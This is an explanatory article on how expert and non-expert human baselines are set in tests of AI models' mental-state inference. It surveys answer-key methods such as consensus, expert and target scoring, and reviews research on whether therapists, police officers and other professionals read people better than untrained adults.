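# Expert and non-expert human baselines in tests of how well AI models read people's mental states

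## What these tests ask and what the human score is for

Mental-state inference means working out what another person believes, knows, wants, intends or feels. People can't observe these states directly, so they infer them from words, faces, actions and what they know of the situation. This relies on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain or predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978 in an article on whether chimpanzees have this ability.

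Researchers have never fully agreed on what to call the ability to read people's mental states. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) polled a panel of more than 40 researchers and recommended "mentalizing". They would reserve "theory of mind" for the everyday psychological knowledge that people use when they mentalize. Research on AI models mostly still uses "theory of mind" in its older, broader sense.

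Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving psychologists' tests to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and writing many new tests for them. To interpret a model's score, they need a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models...* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes a recurring theme in this research, that models show emerging competence on the tests but significant gaps remain between them and people. The measured size of such a gap depends on which people set the human score.

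### Four kinds of question

The best-known of these tests is the false-belief story. In an invented example, Priya puts her umbrella in the hall cupboard and goes upstairs. Her brother borrows it, then hangs it behind the kitchen door. Where will Priya look for it? The correct answer is the cupboard, because she didn't see him move it. Children begin to pass such tests at around age four. Careful test makers pair each story with a true-belief version, such as one in which Priya watches her brother hang the umbrella behind the door. Without that control, a model could get every story right by always naming the first location.

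Emotion recognition tests require less reasoning and more perception. An item might play two seconds of a woman saying "You're early" and offer four words for her state: relieved, amused, irritated, frightened. Other items show a photograph of a face. The person in the photograph may not have felt anything in particular, because the pictures often show actors posing an expression or come from sources such as advertisements, as Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links...*.

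Social-situation questions describe an episode and ask what someone feels, wants or means. For example, Tomas has spent the weekend painting his living room, and a friend who doesn't know this visits and says Tomas must be looking forward to getting rid of that colour. A test might ask whether Tomas feels proud, hurt, bored or frightened. A harder question is whether the friend meant to offend him. Questions about sarcasm, white lies and hints are also of this type, because the listener has to work out why a speaker said something that isn't literally true or isn't the whole point.

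Only the last of the four forms tests guesses about what a real person was thinking and feeling. The psychologist William Ickes developed the method, which Hodges and colleagues describe. Researchers film a person, called the target, in conversation. The target then watches the recording, which stops at chosen points, and reports what they were thinking and feeling at each one. Other people watch the same recording with the same stops and write down their best guess. Independent coders rate how well each guess matches the target's report, using a three- or four-point scale. Suppose the recording stops just after a student says that her job interview "went fine", and she reported thinking, "They had already picked someone else." A viewer who writes "she's worried she didn't get it" might earn partial credit, and one who writes "she's relieved it's over" would earn none.

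The evidence is against treating these four kinds of test as measures of one ability. Hodges and colleagues know of only a few studies that measured both accuracy at inferring a target's reported thoughts and scores on common tests of reading nonverbal signals, and in those studies the two were unrelated. Performance on one test of belief or emotion also often fails to predict performance on another. These findings raise a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Doing well on false-belief stories therefore doesn't establish that a model can read mental states more generally.

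### Items, options and keys

Each question in a test is called an item, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice item are called distractors. Distractors strongly affect how hard an item is. In the item with the recording of the woman, for example, replacing the distractor "frightened" with "impatient" makes the question far harder, although her voice hasn't changed.

Chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Raw percentages are therefore hard to compare between tests with different numbers of options. One common correction subtracts the chance level from the score, then divides the result by the difference between a perfect score and the chance level. A score of 70% is then 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score on a two-option test, and 60% of the way on a four-option test.

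The answer key is the list of answers that count as correct. For Priya's umbrella, the correct answer follows from the story. For a voice or a face, someone has to decide which answers are correct, and different methods can give different keys. Target scoring uses what the observed person says they felt, consensus scoring uses how many people in a general sample chose each answer, and expert scoring uses how many specialists on a panel chose each answer.

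Tests that use video usually ask about a nonverbal cue, meaning an observable gesture, posture, expression or vocal feature. In some of these tests, the answer key labels certain cues as having no psychological meaning, such as a man scratching his nose because it itches. Over-interpretation is when a person or model assigns a psychological meaning to such a cue, for example by reading anxiety into the scratch.

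### One number, three jobs

Two benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 show how researchers have usually obtained the human score. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models...*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) used one group of people for each task in EPITOME, a set of six written tasks taken from psychology. Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answered three of the tasks, and undergraduates answered the other three. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a set of 5,000 items that GPT-4 wrote from templates. According to the paper's appendix, the human baseline came from 20 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, who were paid $12.05 an hour. Neither benchmark had a trained group for comparison.

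A baseline like that can describe typical performance, and EPITOME uses it well for this. Because the researchers kept each person's score, they could place a model within the range of human scores. GPT-3, the main model they tested, landed in the 16th percentile on stories with nested beliefs ("Anne knows that Bob believes that Charlie saw..."). On questions about the characters' minds in a Hemingway short story, it beat 73% of participants. The human average on those questions was only 46%, which is fine as a description of how people did.

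The human score is much less useful for a second purpose, showing that the items can be solved. If people average 46%, the questions may be hard, the participants may be hurrying, or the answer key may be wrong. People scored below 60% on one version of a task about the word "some", and Jones and colleagues suspected the wording. When someone who has checked two of three pizzas says that "some" have cheese in the crust, it isn't clear whether "some" refers to the two or the three. BigToM's hardest condition, where people got 72% of the false-belief items right, raises a similar doubt. For example, a barista makes a latte from a pitcher after a coworker has swapped the oat milk in it for almond milk, and the reader must infer from her action what she thinks is inside. Gandhi and colleagues attributed the errors to unavoidable uncertainty about what the character had noticed, which seems right,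 since the barista might have seen the swap and not cared.

Test items are solvable if someone can reliably get them right. An expert ceiling is an expert score used to show this, and treated as the highest score to expect. Treating it as the highest is an assumption, since an untrained person could score higher.

The third use of the human score is to set a threshold for claims such as "human-level". Gandhi and colleagues used the phrase for GPT-4's predictions of what a character would do next, adding "or even slightly better". Their comparison was with the 20 people from Prolific. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) contrast language benchmarks with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and with the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where IBM's Watson played two of the show's greatest champions. They argue that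 language researchers often estimate the human baseline naively or vaguely and then treat it as a fixed level that systems need to beat.

A model that has learned nothing relevant can pass a low threshold. One EPITOME task asks whether a remark such as "it's cold in here" is a request to turn on the heater, and the answer depends on whether the speaker knows the heater is broken. GPT-3 said yes every time and scored 50%, exactly the chance level. People averaged about 63%, and the difference was not statistically significant, so by the usual test GPT-3 did no worse than people even though it ignored what the speaker knew. Jones and colleagues pointed out this problem, which the average scores alone would not reveal.

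Researchers have since tested more models on both benchmarks. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) reran EPITOME's false-belief stories on 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best reached 74.5%, against 82.7% for the original participants, but these models were far smaller than the leading systems. On a corrected version of BigToM, larger models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between about 94% and 99%, according to figures that de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) collected in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. When models score that high, the average online participant's score is no longer an informative threshold.

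### Adding a trained group

A non-expert baseline, which some papers call a "lay" baseline, is the score of people with no professional training in the skill tested. An expert baseline is the score of people with relevant training, such as clinical psychologists or counsellors. The table below gives invented results for a test with four options per item, on which a model scores 78%.

| Reference | Score | Model's position |
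| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25% | 53 points above |
| Average of 50 untrained adults | 71% | 7 points above |
| Average of 10 counsellors | 84% | 6 points below |
| Best single untrained adult | 93% | 15 points below |

The model scores above the untrained average in the second row and below the counsellors in the third, so it can accurately be called either "above human level" or "below human level". The counsellors' score shows that there is still room for improvement on the test, which a reader might not realise from the untrained average alone. The last row shows that the experts' score isn't the upper limit, and that some people reach it without formal qualifications.

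Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Motions*, used a "dual baseline" for Motion2Mind, their benchmark of body language. In its first part, they tested four psychologists with counselling certificates and five graduate students with no expertise in psychology. They said they aimed to highlight gaps between models and human understanding. A trained group is also useful to anyone considering a model for a counselling service, because they will want to know how it compares with counsellors.

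Comparing professionals with non-experts also helps check the test itself. If professionals outscore everyone else, that is some evidence that the items measure a skill their work demands. If they don't, their training may not build that skill, or the test may measure something else, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

This would be a smaller worry in chemistry or law. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, notes that expert-level performance is often the threshold for high competence in those fields. It requires reports to state the experts' domain and their education or relevant professional experience. This requirement works because hardly anyone picks up the material of a chemistry degree by accident, and the same is true of law. A layperson will do badly on a question about reaction yields for lack of training.

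Reading other people is different, since nearly every adult practises it daily. *Vicarious representation* (2020), a philosophical paper on social cognition, points out that it would be very difficult to get by without attributing beliefs and desires to others. A counselling certificate shows that its holder has studied how to help clients, but it isn't direct evidence that they can tell irritation from impatience in a stranger's voice. Whether professional training improves that kind of accuracy is an empirical question.

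Even within one paper, the word "expert" can refer to different people. The BigToM paper uses it for the researchers who wrote earlier test stories and for two of its own authors, who checked a sample of GPT-4's output. "Non-expert" is also imprecise, because it means someone without professional training, who may still have had a lot of practice. The graduate students who took the Motion2Mind test had no expertise in psychology, but they had all spent their lives guessing what parents, teachers and friends were thinking.

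## How the correct answer is decided

In a hypothetical test item, a short recording shows Ilse saying "No, really, it's fine" just after her manager has given the window desk to a newcomer. Viewers choose whether she feels (A) relaxed or (B) resentful. In a large sample, 70% choose A. Ilse later tells the researchers that she felt resentful, so a perceptive viewer would answer B. Whether B is scored as correct depends on whether the answer key is based on her report or on the majority's choice.

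| Source of the key | Credit for B | Credit for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus scoring | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Expert scoring, if the panel splits like the sample | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Expert scoring, if 81% of the panel choose B | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Target scoring, using Ilse's own report | 1 | 0 |
| A theory that predicts resentment after an unfair loss | 1 | 0 |
| A written version of the scene that settles what she feels | 1 | 0 |

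On a test with 20 items like this one, consensus scoring would give 6 points to the perceptive viewer and 14 to someone who misread Ilse every time.

### Keys fixed by a story

False-belief stories, like the one about Priya's umbrella, have the least controversial answer keys because the author decides every relevant fact. Nobody needs to survey the public or convene a panel to determine the correct answer, and each response scores 1 or 0.

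This kind of key fails when the text leaves out something the answer depends on, as when BigToM doesn't make clear whether a barista noticed that someone swapped the milk. A careful reader who sees the gap can then score lower than a careless reader who misses it. The key also suits some questions better than others, because an author can decide where an umbrella is far more easily than whether a pause sounded hurt.

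For richer stories, the text alone is not enough to decide the correct answer. In *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*, Wang, Dsouza and colleagues (2025) used ten true episodes they had collected from 17- and 18-year-olds. One writer describes a Halloween attraction so loud that she had to keep her fingers in her ears, which made her self-conscious. An actor playing a ferryman noticed, limped off and came back with earplugs without dropping his role. Respondents have to explain why she appreciated that he stayed in character. According to the key, it let him help her without drawing attention to her. An answer about keeping the experience immersive for everyone is wrong, though a sensible reader might well give it.

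The writer's own interpretation determines the correct answer, so this key is partly a form of target scoring. The questions were hard. Among 1,733 people aged 13 to 30, between 16% and 58% answered correctly, depending on the story.

### Counting answers: the MSCEIT

The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) was for years the most widely used test of emotional intelligence as an ability, meaning how well people reason about emotions. In some of its 141 items, people rate on a five-point scale how much happiness a face shows. Chew, Zain and Hassan (2013), in *Emotional intelligence and academic performance in first and final year medical students*, describe the test's two scoring keys, one based on the answers of a general sample of 5,000 people and the other on those of 21 emotion experts. They used the expert key in their study because they thought it better suited to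 a measure of ability.

Both keys give each answer credit equal to the proportion of people who chose it. Wilhelm (2005), in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, gives the example of a face for which 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the sample choose the five levels of happiness. Someone who picks the middle level earns 0.40, and someone who picks "extreme" earns 0.10. The score for each set of items is the average of these credits. The highest possible score therefore goes to a person who always picks the most popular answer.

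The test's creators, Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, defended using the majority's answer as the correct one in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001). They argued that emotional expression evolved and that people across cultures recognise it, so what most people see in a face is good evidence of what it means. Critics had suggested that such a test might measure conformity. Mayer and his co-authors replied that reading comprehension tests also reward people for getting the same point as everyone else, but are not considered tests of conformity.

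That reply holds only where the majority is right. The two sides disagree, for example, about whether most people can spot a fake smile. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, hold that only a few people can, so a consensus key would penalise the people it should reward. Mayer and colleagues thought the general public could probably do it too, though less reliably than experts. If they were right, individual errors would mostly cancel out and the most common answer would still be correct. Counting answers can't settle the disagreement, because a key built from majority answers always marks the majority as correct.

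Consensus keys can also disadvantage minorities within the sample. Barchard and Russell showed this in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* for keys that credit only the most common answer. If a sample's 60 women read a face as annoyed and its 40 men read it as bored, all the men are marked wrong, whatever the person in the photograph felt.

### What 21 experts added

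Twenty-one members of an international society for emotion research answered the questions to create the expert key. A test-taker who chose the same answer as 81% of the experts earned 0.81, according to *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025).

Neither a counselling certificate nor membership of a research society is direct evidence of skill at reading people. Selecting people by how they rated their own skill wouldn't have produced a better panel. Among 3,000 people who took the revised test and rated themselves on statements such as "I am an expert at reading other people's emotions", test scores and self-ratings were practically uncorrelated (−0.07).

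The two keys gave nearly the same results when Mayer and his co-authors scored more than 2,000 people with both, correlating at 0.98. On an earlier test by the same group, the correlation had been only 0.26 in one analysis and 0.48 in another. Two of the authors had served as the experts for that earlier test, and they argued that two people were too few for a reliable panel. Fiori and colleagues suspected instead that the authors had changed the test in a way that made the keys agree more, perhaps making the items worse.

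The figure of 0.98 is weak evidence that the experts knew more than the public, because a random group of 21 people would also tend to favour the same options as 5,000 others. Wilhelm concluded that agreement between the keys wasn't enough to justify the scoring.

Agreement within the panel is more informative. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0*, found that the experts agreed with one another more than the general sample did, particularly in areas where research offers clearer answers, such as faces. Real knowledge would explain this, but people may also agree simply because they have read the same research.

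Fiori and colleagues compared the expert and consensus keys item by item, using their own respondents for the consensus key. The correlation between the two keys was above 0.90 for 97 of the 141 items, but negative or close to zero for 12. Without outside evidence of the right answers, those 12 items can't show whether the experts saw something that most people missed.

### Which people the test could separate

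Fiori and colleagues also examined which test-takers the MSCEIT can distinguish. They gave the French version to 729 people in Belgium, scored the answers with the expert key and analysed them using item response theory, which places people's ability and items' difficulty on a single scale. An item gives the most information about people whose ability is close to its difficulty. A question that nearly everyone gets right can identify someone who struggles, but it can't distinguish a good reader of emotions from an excellent one.

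Most of the items were too easy. The test gave the most information about people more than one standard deviation below the average, roughly the bottom sixth. People of average and high ability tended to give the same answers. On 15 of the 20 face items and 28 of the 30 picture items, the most common response was that the emotion was "not at all present", so people got top marks largely for saying that emotions were absent.

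If trained counsellors and untrained office workers are all at least average, the original MSCEIT could give both groups similar scores even if the counsellors were much better. A finding of "no difference" would then reflect the test's items more than the effect of training. The same limit applies to language models' scores on tests of this kind.

### Why the authors changed the scoring

The MSCEIT's developers long defended its scoring method, including in *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012), but by 2025 they had replaced it. In their paper on the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues report that critics had argued a general consensus could miss people who were particularly good at understanding emotions, and that switching to an expert consensus hadn't ended the concern.

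The new method, called "veridical scoring", used a panel of eight psychologists with doctorates and published research in the field. The experts received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the research on each of the test's four areas. They then rated every response option for 159 items, giving 2 for full credit, 0 for none and sometimes 1 for partial credit. When they disagreed, they discussed the item, and four of them met in person. After a pilot study, the research team referred eight doubtful items back to the panel, which rejected six. Later cuts for length, fairness and statistical reasons reduced the test to 83 scored items.

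This procedure is better than polling conference-goers because a test-taker no longer loses credit when a fifth of the experts misread the question, and the panel can cite research to support an answer. But one confident member can sway the others during discussion, and removing items without a clear answer may remove some of the hard ones that would have distinguished skilled people. When the video items proved too easy, the researchers overrode the panel and withdrew the partial credit it had allowed on them.

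The revised test is still less precise for high scorers. The authors estimate that a score of 130 (where the average is 100) is accurate to within about 15 points, and a score of 85 to within about 9. They had tried to even out the precision, and they suggest that this pattern may be typical of tests about understanding people.

Mayer and colleagues also gave both versions to 221 people. The scores correlated at 0.69 after statistical corrections, so a person's standing could shift noticeably from one test to the other. The new version had different items and response formats as well as a different scoring key, so it is impossible to tell how much of the shift came from the scoring.

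### Keys taken from a theory

A test maker can also decide the answers before anyone has voted on them. Haag, Bellinghausen and Jilinskaya-Pandey (2021) did this for QEPro, an emotional intelligence test for managers in French-speaking workplaces. They defined each skill, looked up what experiments had found about it and used those findings to write both the correct and the wrong options. Some items rely on the idea that emotions in the same family follow each other in order of intensity. An item might describe a team leader who is irritated by interruptions and ask what she'll feel if they continue. Under the theory, the correct answer is anger, even if most people choose sadness.

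A theory used to decide the correct answer may be wrong, or right only on average. Mayer and colleagues gave the example in 2001 of a question about why Billy beat up Bobby. Most people would say that Billy was unhappy with himself, as early psychological theories of bullying held. Research at the time suggested that bullies tend to have high self-esteem, which would make "felt very good about himself" correct. Mayer and colleagues were uneasy about marking the popular answer wrong, because psychologists dispute such findings and often reverse them. Even a sound finding about bullies in general doesn't establish what Billy felt.

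### When specialists write the key

Expert and theory keys have the same circularity problem. Suppose the members of a panel all trained with a textbook that treats folded arms as a sign of defensiveness. One item shows a man folding his arms in a cold room, and 80% of the panel choose "defensive". If each answer scores the share of the panel that chose it, a newly qualified specialist who used the same textbook will probably earn 0.80. An untrained viewer who noticed the open window and chose "cold" can earn at most 0.20. That difference would look like a benefit of expertise.

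A language model can benefit in the same way. If its training data included the textbook or others like it, the model may have learned to associate "folded arms" with "defensive", and it could score 0.80 without using any information about the room. The risk is greatest when the answer key comes from a published reference work, such as the body-language dictionary behind Motion2Mind.

Mayer and colleagues explained the agreement between the original MSCEIT's expert and consensus answer keys by saying that experts on emotion become experts partly by studying what people in general think. If so, the expert key is a refined version of the consensus key and can't serve as an independent check on it.

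Their defence was that ordinary intelligence tests also rely on judgement. For the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a team had to agree how much credit different definitions of a word deserved. This is true, and Wilhelm classed consensus, expert and target scoring together as ways of measuring agreement with an authority. But tests differ in whether anything can overrule the authority. Many children believe that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and an experiment can show them that they are mistaken. It could also correct a panel of physicists. For an item about Ilse's feelings, the closest equivalent to an experiment is asking her.

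### Asking the person

William Ickes's procedure is the main systematic attempt to use people's own reports of their thoughts as the correct answer. Viewers guess what a filmed person reported thinking, which measures what psychologists call empathic accuracy. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, used the procedure with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and were studying in the United States. Each man was filmed in an interview of about ten minutes with a graduate student. He then paused the recording wherever he remembered having had a thought or feeling, and typed it.

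Next, 326 White American undergraduates each guessed the thoughts of four of the men. The researchers converted the coders' ratings to a scale on which a perfect score is 1.

The average was 0.09, lower than in earlier studies, but the task is hard, partly because people often don't say what they are thinking. One man said he didn't like to describe himself, but he was thinking about an idea he had recently had, "don't follow yourself", which nobody could be expected to guess.

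This method's great advantage is that a lone perceptive viewer can be right when everyone else is wrong. On Ilse's item, the 30% who chose B would be marked correct. Specialists have no built-in advantage, since they didn't write the answer key.

The main weakness of using self-reports as the correct answer is that they can be wrong. The men reconstructed their thoughts from memory, and people forget what they felt, tidy it up or never quite knew it. The men also probably left out some uncharitable thoughts, because the interviewer, a White woman, had asked them to compare the role of women in American and Middle Eastern society, and they knew that researchers would read what they typed. A viewer who correctly guessed a thought they had left out would score 0.

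A good score also doesn't prove that a viewer was reading the individual. Students whose guesses drew more on stereotypes of Middle Eastern men were more accurate, which the researchers hadn't expected. In earlier experiments that Hodges and Kezer describe, people who only heard the target did about as well as people who could also see the target, and people who read a transcript did better than those who had only the video. Success on this task therefore depends heavily on following what someone says and much less on reading their face.

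Target scoring also works for fewer kinds of questions than the other methods. It needs a real person who can report on a real moment, so it can't provide the correct answer to a question about the best way to calm an angry colleague. Mayer and colleagues, who tried target scoring and dropped it, add that some targets react in unusual ways.

### Models as markers

When people answer in their own words, someone has to judge whether each answer matches the key, which is slow. For the ten stories that included the ferryman, Wang and colleagues needed at least 14 hours to train each human coder, and they estimated the marking itself at about 158 hours. They therefore tested whether language models could do the marking. They gave the models the story, the question, the marking guide and a participant's answer, and asked them to mark the answer right or wrong.

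GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best. It gave the same mark as the human coders 89.4% of the time, and 92.8% after further training on 500 marked answers. A marker that ignored the answers and always gave the more common mark for each story would have matched the coders about 64% of the time. The trained model's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.83 out of a maximum of 1, indicating strong agreement.

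The paper also reports that on most of the stories, the model agreed with the lead coder, who settled disputes, more closely than two trained coders did. In the paper's table, the model agreed more closely in six of nine comparisons and less closely in three, two of them on the same story. The text describes that story as the only exception, but one coder also agreed slightly more closely than the model on a different story.

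How the researchers calculated these figures is a more serious problem. They state that they used only the answers on which the model and the coder disagreed. But each answer was marked right or wrong, so the lead coder had to side with one of them each time. The two therefore couldn't both agree closely with the lead coder, as they do in most of the comparisons. The figures probably also include the answers on which the model and the coder agreed, with their shared mark counted as correct without a review by the lead coder. Either way, mistakes that the model and the coder shared would have gone unnoticed.

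High agreement with a lead coder shows that a model can apply a marking guide much as that person would, which is useful for anyone with thousands of answers to mark, but the guide may still misread what the story's author meant. If the lead coder had misunderstood why the young woman liked the ferryman's performance, a model that agreed perfectly with the coder would apply the same misunderstanding to all 1,733 answers.

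Agreement with human coders also doesn't show that the model can work out what people are thinking. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models were reading minds or just following a complicated manual, but one of their results bears on the question. They trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, to mark each story's answers. It had only the answers and the marks that people gave them, not the story, the question or the marking guide. The larger version of RoBERTa matched the human coders 92.0% of the time, less than one percentage point below GPT-4o.

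## Whether professional training makes people better at reading others

A meaningful expert baseline needs both a sound answer key and experts who are better at the task than other people. Psychologists have tested several times whether experts are better, and have found inconsistent support for the idea. People naturally assume it because therapists spend their working days with people who struggle to say what they feel.

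### A year and a half of therapy training

The most direct test is to measure the same people before and after training. Döllinger, Letellier and colleagues did this at Stockholm University in *Trainee psychotherapists’ emotion recognition accuracy during 1.5 years of psychotherapy education* (2023). They compared 49 trainee psychotherapists with 105 undergraduates, mostly in psychology and related subjects, who had no clinical training. Everyone took emotion recognition tests when the trainees were starting to see patients, and the researchers invited everyone back about a year and a half later, at the end of the trainees' supervised clinical work.

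The main test has 72 recordings of actors expressing one of twelve emotions, such as relief, pride or irritation. Some recordings have only sound, some only a picture and some both. The actors speak a made-up language, so the words don't reveal the emotion. In a second test, an emotional face appears for a fifth of a second between two neutral ones, and people choose from seven emotions. Psychologists call such brief expressions micro expressions.

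The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect and people lose credit for overusing an answer. The "start" columns cover everyone, and the "end" columns cover only those who came back.

| Test | Trainees, start | Trainees, end | Controls, start | Controls, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 72 recordings | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Sound only | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Picture only | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
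| Sound and picture | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Micro expressions | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The trainees started with a moderate lead on the main test, all of it from recordings with sound; the two groups scored the same on silent video. A year and a half later, the trainees' overall score hadn't changed and the controls had caught up. Both groups improved on micro expressions, but the controls improved more, by an estimated 15 percentage points compared with 6 for the trainees.

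Of the 154 people who started, 82 didn't return for the second test, including 61% of the controls and 37% of the trainees. If the weakest undergraduates had left, the control average would have risen without anyone improving. Döllinger and colleagues found that low starting scores didn't predict who left, and an analysis of only the people who took both tests gave the same result. But undergraduates who come back after 18 months may be unusually keen, and keen students may improve more than others. The controls' gain is therefore less certain than the trainees' lack of gain, which doesn't depend on the controls. The trainees' estimated change on the main test was zero, give or take about three points.

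One possible reason is that nobody had taught them this skill directly. The course included role plays, filmed supervision and much discussion of patients' emotions, but no drills in recognising expressions. Alternatively, the test may be unable to detect improvement in people like these.

A second experiment at the same university makes the latter unlikely. Döllinger, Högman and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee psychotherapists’ emotion recognition accuracy improves after training*, randomly assigned 68 trainee therapists to one of three computer courses, each with three weekly sessions. One group practised with voices, faces and bodies, another with micro expressions, and a comparison group did unrelated exercises. A week after the last session, the trainees who had practised with voices, faces and bodies had improved more than the other two groups on the same 72 recordings, an improvement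 that a year and a half of ordinary training had not produced.

The gains were narrow, though. A year later, that group was still ahead of the comparison group on recordings with only sound or only a picture, but not on recordings with both or on the test as a whole. The benefit of the micro-expression course had disappeared. Neither course gave trainees an advantage on a separate test that included words as well as expressions and measured how well they recognised patients' emotions in medical settings.

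### Therapists on familiar ground

The earlier studies that Döllinger and colleagues review had conflicting results. In two studies that used photographs of faces, counselling trainees did no better than undergraduates, and a small group of practising therapists did no better than matched controls, although the therapists were better at drawing inferences from language. In a larger study, also with photographs, people just starting psychotherapy training outscored trainee coaches and a sample of the general population.

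The result most favourable to experience came from a study that used a recorded therapy session. Experienced therapists and psychology students who hoped to become therapists judged the emotions in it from the full video, a version with the words filtered out, and a transcript. The therapists were much more accurate at identifying nonverbal expressions. The students seemed to rely more on combining what they saw with the words they heard.

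Therapists are more familiar with therapy sessions than with actors expressing pride in nonsense syllables. After several hundred clients, a therapist may have learned that people often laugh when they start to describe something painful. That would help with reading a recorded session but hardly at all with reading the actors. So the Stockholm trainees may have improved in ways the computer tests missed, a possibility Döllinger and her co-authors also raise.

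Comparing experienced therapists with students can't isolate the effect of experience, because the two groups differ in other ways. In *Expertise in Clinical Psychology*, which compared five levels of experience, the novice students were 24 years old on average and the therapists with at least ten years' practice were 49. Therapists who find they are bad at reading clients may also leave the profession early. Those who remain would then outscore students even if nobody had learned anything on the job.

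### What therapists report about themselves

In *‘Rich’ and ‘poor’ in mentalizing*, Rogoff, Moulton-Perkins and colleagues (2021) used questionnaires to look for "expert mentalizers". The respondents were 51 psychological therapists, most still in training; 35 members of the public who picked up the forms in London cafés; and 43 people with borderline personality disorder, which is associated with difficulty making sense of one's own and other people's feelings. They responded to statements such as "People's thoughts are a mystery to me".

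Therapists scored higher than the public on understanding themselves, averaging 43.0 against 38.2. On understanding others they averaged 40.1 against 38.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected therapists to score higher on both, with the wider margin on understanding others.

These are self-reports, and nobody in the study had to read another person. Self-ratings are a poor guide to skill, as their near-zero correlation with MSCEIT 2 scores showed. Rogoff and his co-authors acknowledge that therapists may also know how to present themselves as proficient. Even the therapists' lead in self-understanding is doubtful, because they scored about the same as the public on another questionnaire, which measured difficulty describing one's feelings.

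The bias could also run the other way. Rogoff and his co-authors hold that good mentalizing includes a realistic sense of how opaque other minds are, so a thoughtful therapist might agree that people's thoughts are a mystery and get a lower score for it. The scale for understanding others didn't separate the public from the people with borderline personality disorder either, so it may not be sensitive enough to detect real differences. The study is weak evidence about how well therapists read others, but it does show that the therapists didn't claim much of an advantage.

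### Professionals and lies

Research on lie detection has involved far more people. It also tests mental-state inference, because judges must work out whether the speaker believes what they are saying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 short statements by strangers, half of them lies. Average accuracy across the studies was about 54%, when guessing would give 50%. People recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

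The analysis included 2,842 "experts", meaning anyone whose background researchers considered relevant. These experts, who included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers, auditors and criminals, averaged 54.51%, against 53.31% for everyone else. Their advantage is tiny but statistically significant, although *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) cites the same two figures for its claim that professionals do no better than novices.

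The claim that experts are "no better" is based on two other results in the original paper. When Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between the studies, such as whether judges could hear the speaker, the averages became 53.81% and 53.29%. In 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts had judged the same statements, the experts did worse by 0.025 of a standard deviation, a negligible difference. The 95% confidence interval allowed for an expert advantage of at most 0.055.

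Whether this means that professionals have no special skill at reading people in general depends on why lie detection is so hard. Cash and her co-authors describe two explanations. People may look for the wrong signs, or liars may behave so much like truth-tellers that there is hardly anything to notice. The meta-analyses they cite support the second. If it's right, lie detection is a poor test of expertise, because even an excellent observer would have little to work with. Observers have more to work with when judging emotions. The Stockholm trainees scored 0.64 on recordings with sound and picture, far above what guessing among twelve options would give.

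The lie-detection results are still a good reason to distrust professionals' reputations for reading people. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019) cites a review by Vrij that put the accuracy of law enforcement personnel at about 56%. Curci and her colleagues add that professionals may be overconfident, and they cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.04 between people's confidence and their accuracy. This suggests that an experienced interrogator who feels certain is hardly more likely to be right than one who has doubts.

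### What police officers look for

*Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020) concludes that decades of research have found no reliable nonverbal sign of lying. It adds that professionals in law and psychology share the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact and fidget.

Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Strong, but Wrong*, asked 95 Dutch police officers and 104 students to name good signs of lying. The officers were detectives or interrogators with an average of 22 years' service, and none had trained in lie detection. Both groups mostly named nonverbal signs. About half of the students (52%) named avoiding eye contact, compared with 23% of the officers. The officers were more likely to mention contradictions in a person's story (32% compared with 9%), which research does support as a sign of lying.

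The officers also looked better informed about specific features of what people say. On 13 features that research links to truth or lying, the officers as a group leaned the right way on eight and the students on five. But the average officer answered no more of these questions correctly than the average student (38% against 40%). Officers answered "don't know" to 27% of all the questions about what people say, against 8% for students, which would have lowered their score.

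Bogaard and her co-authors suggest that the officers named fewer nonverbal signs because Dutch interrogation training teaches officers not to judge credibility from behaviour. If so, the training helped by teaching them to ignore such signs.

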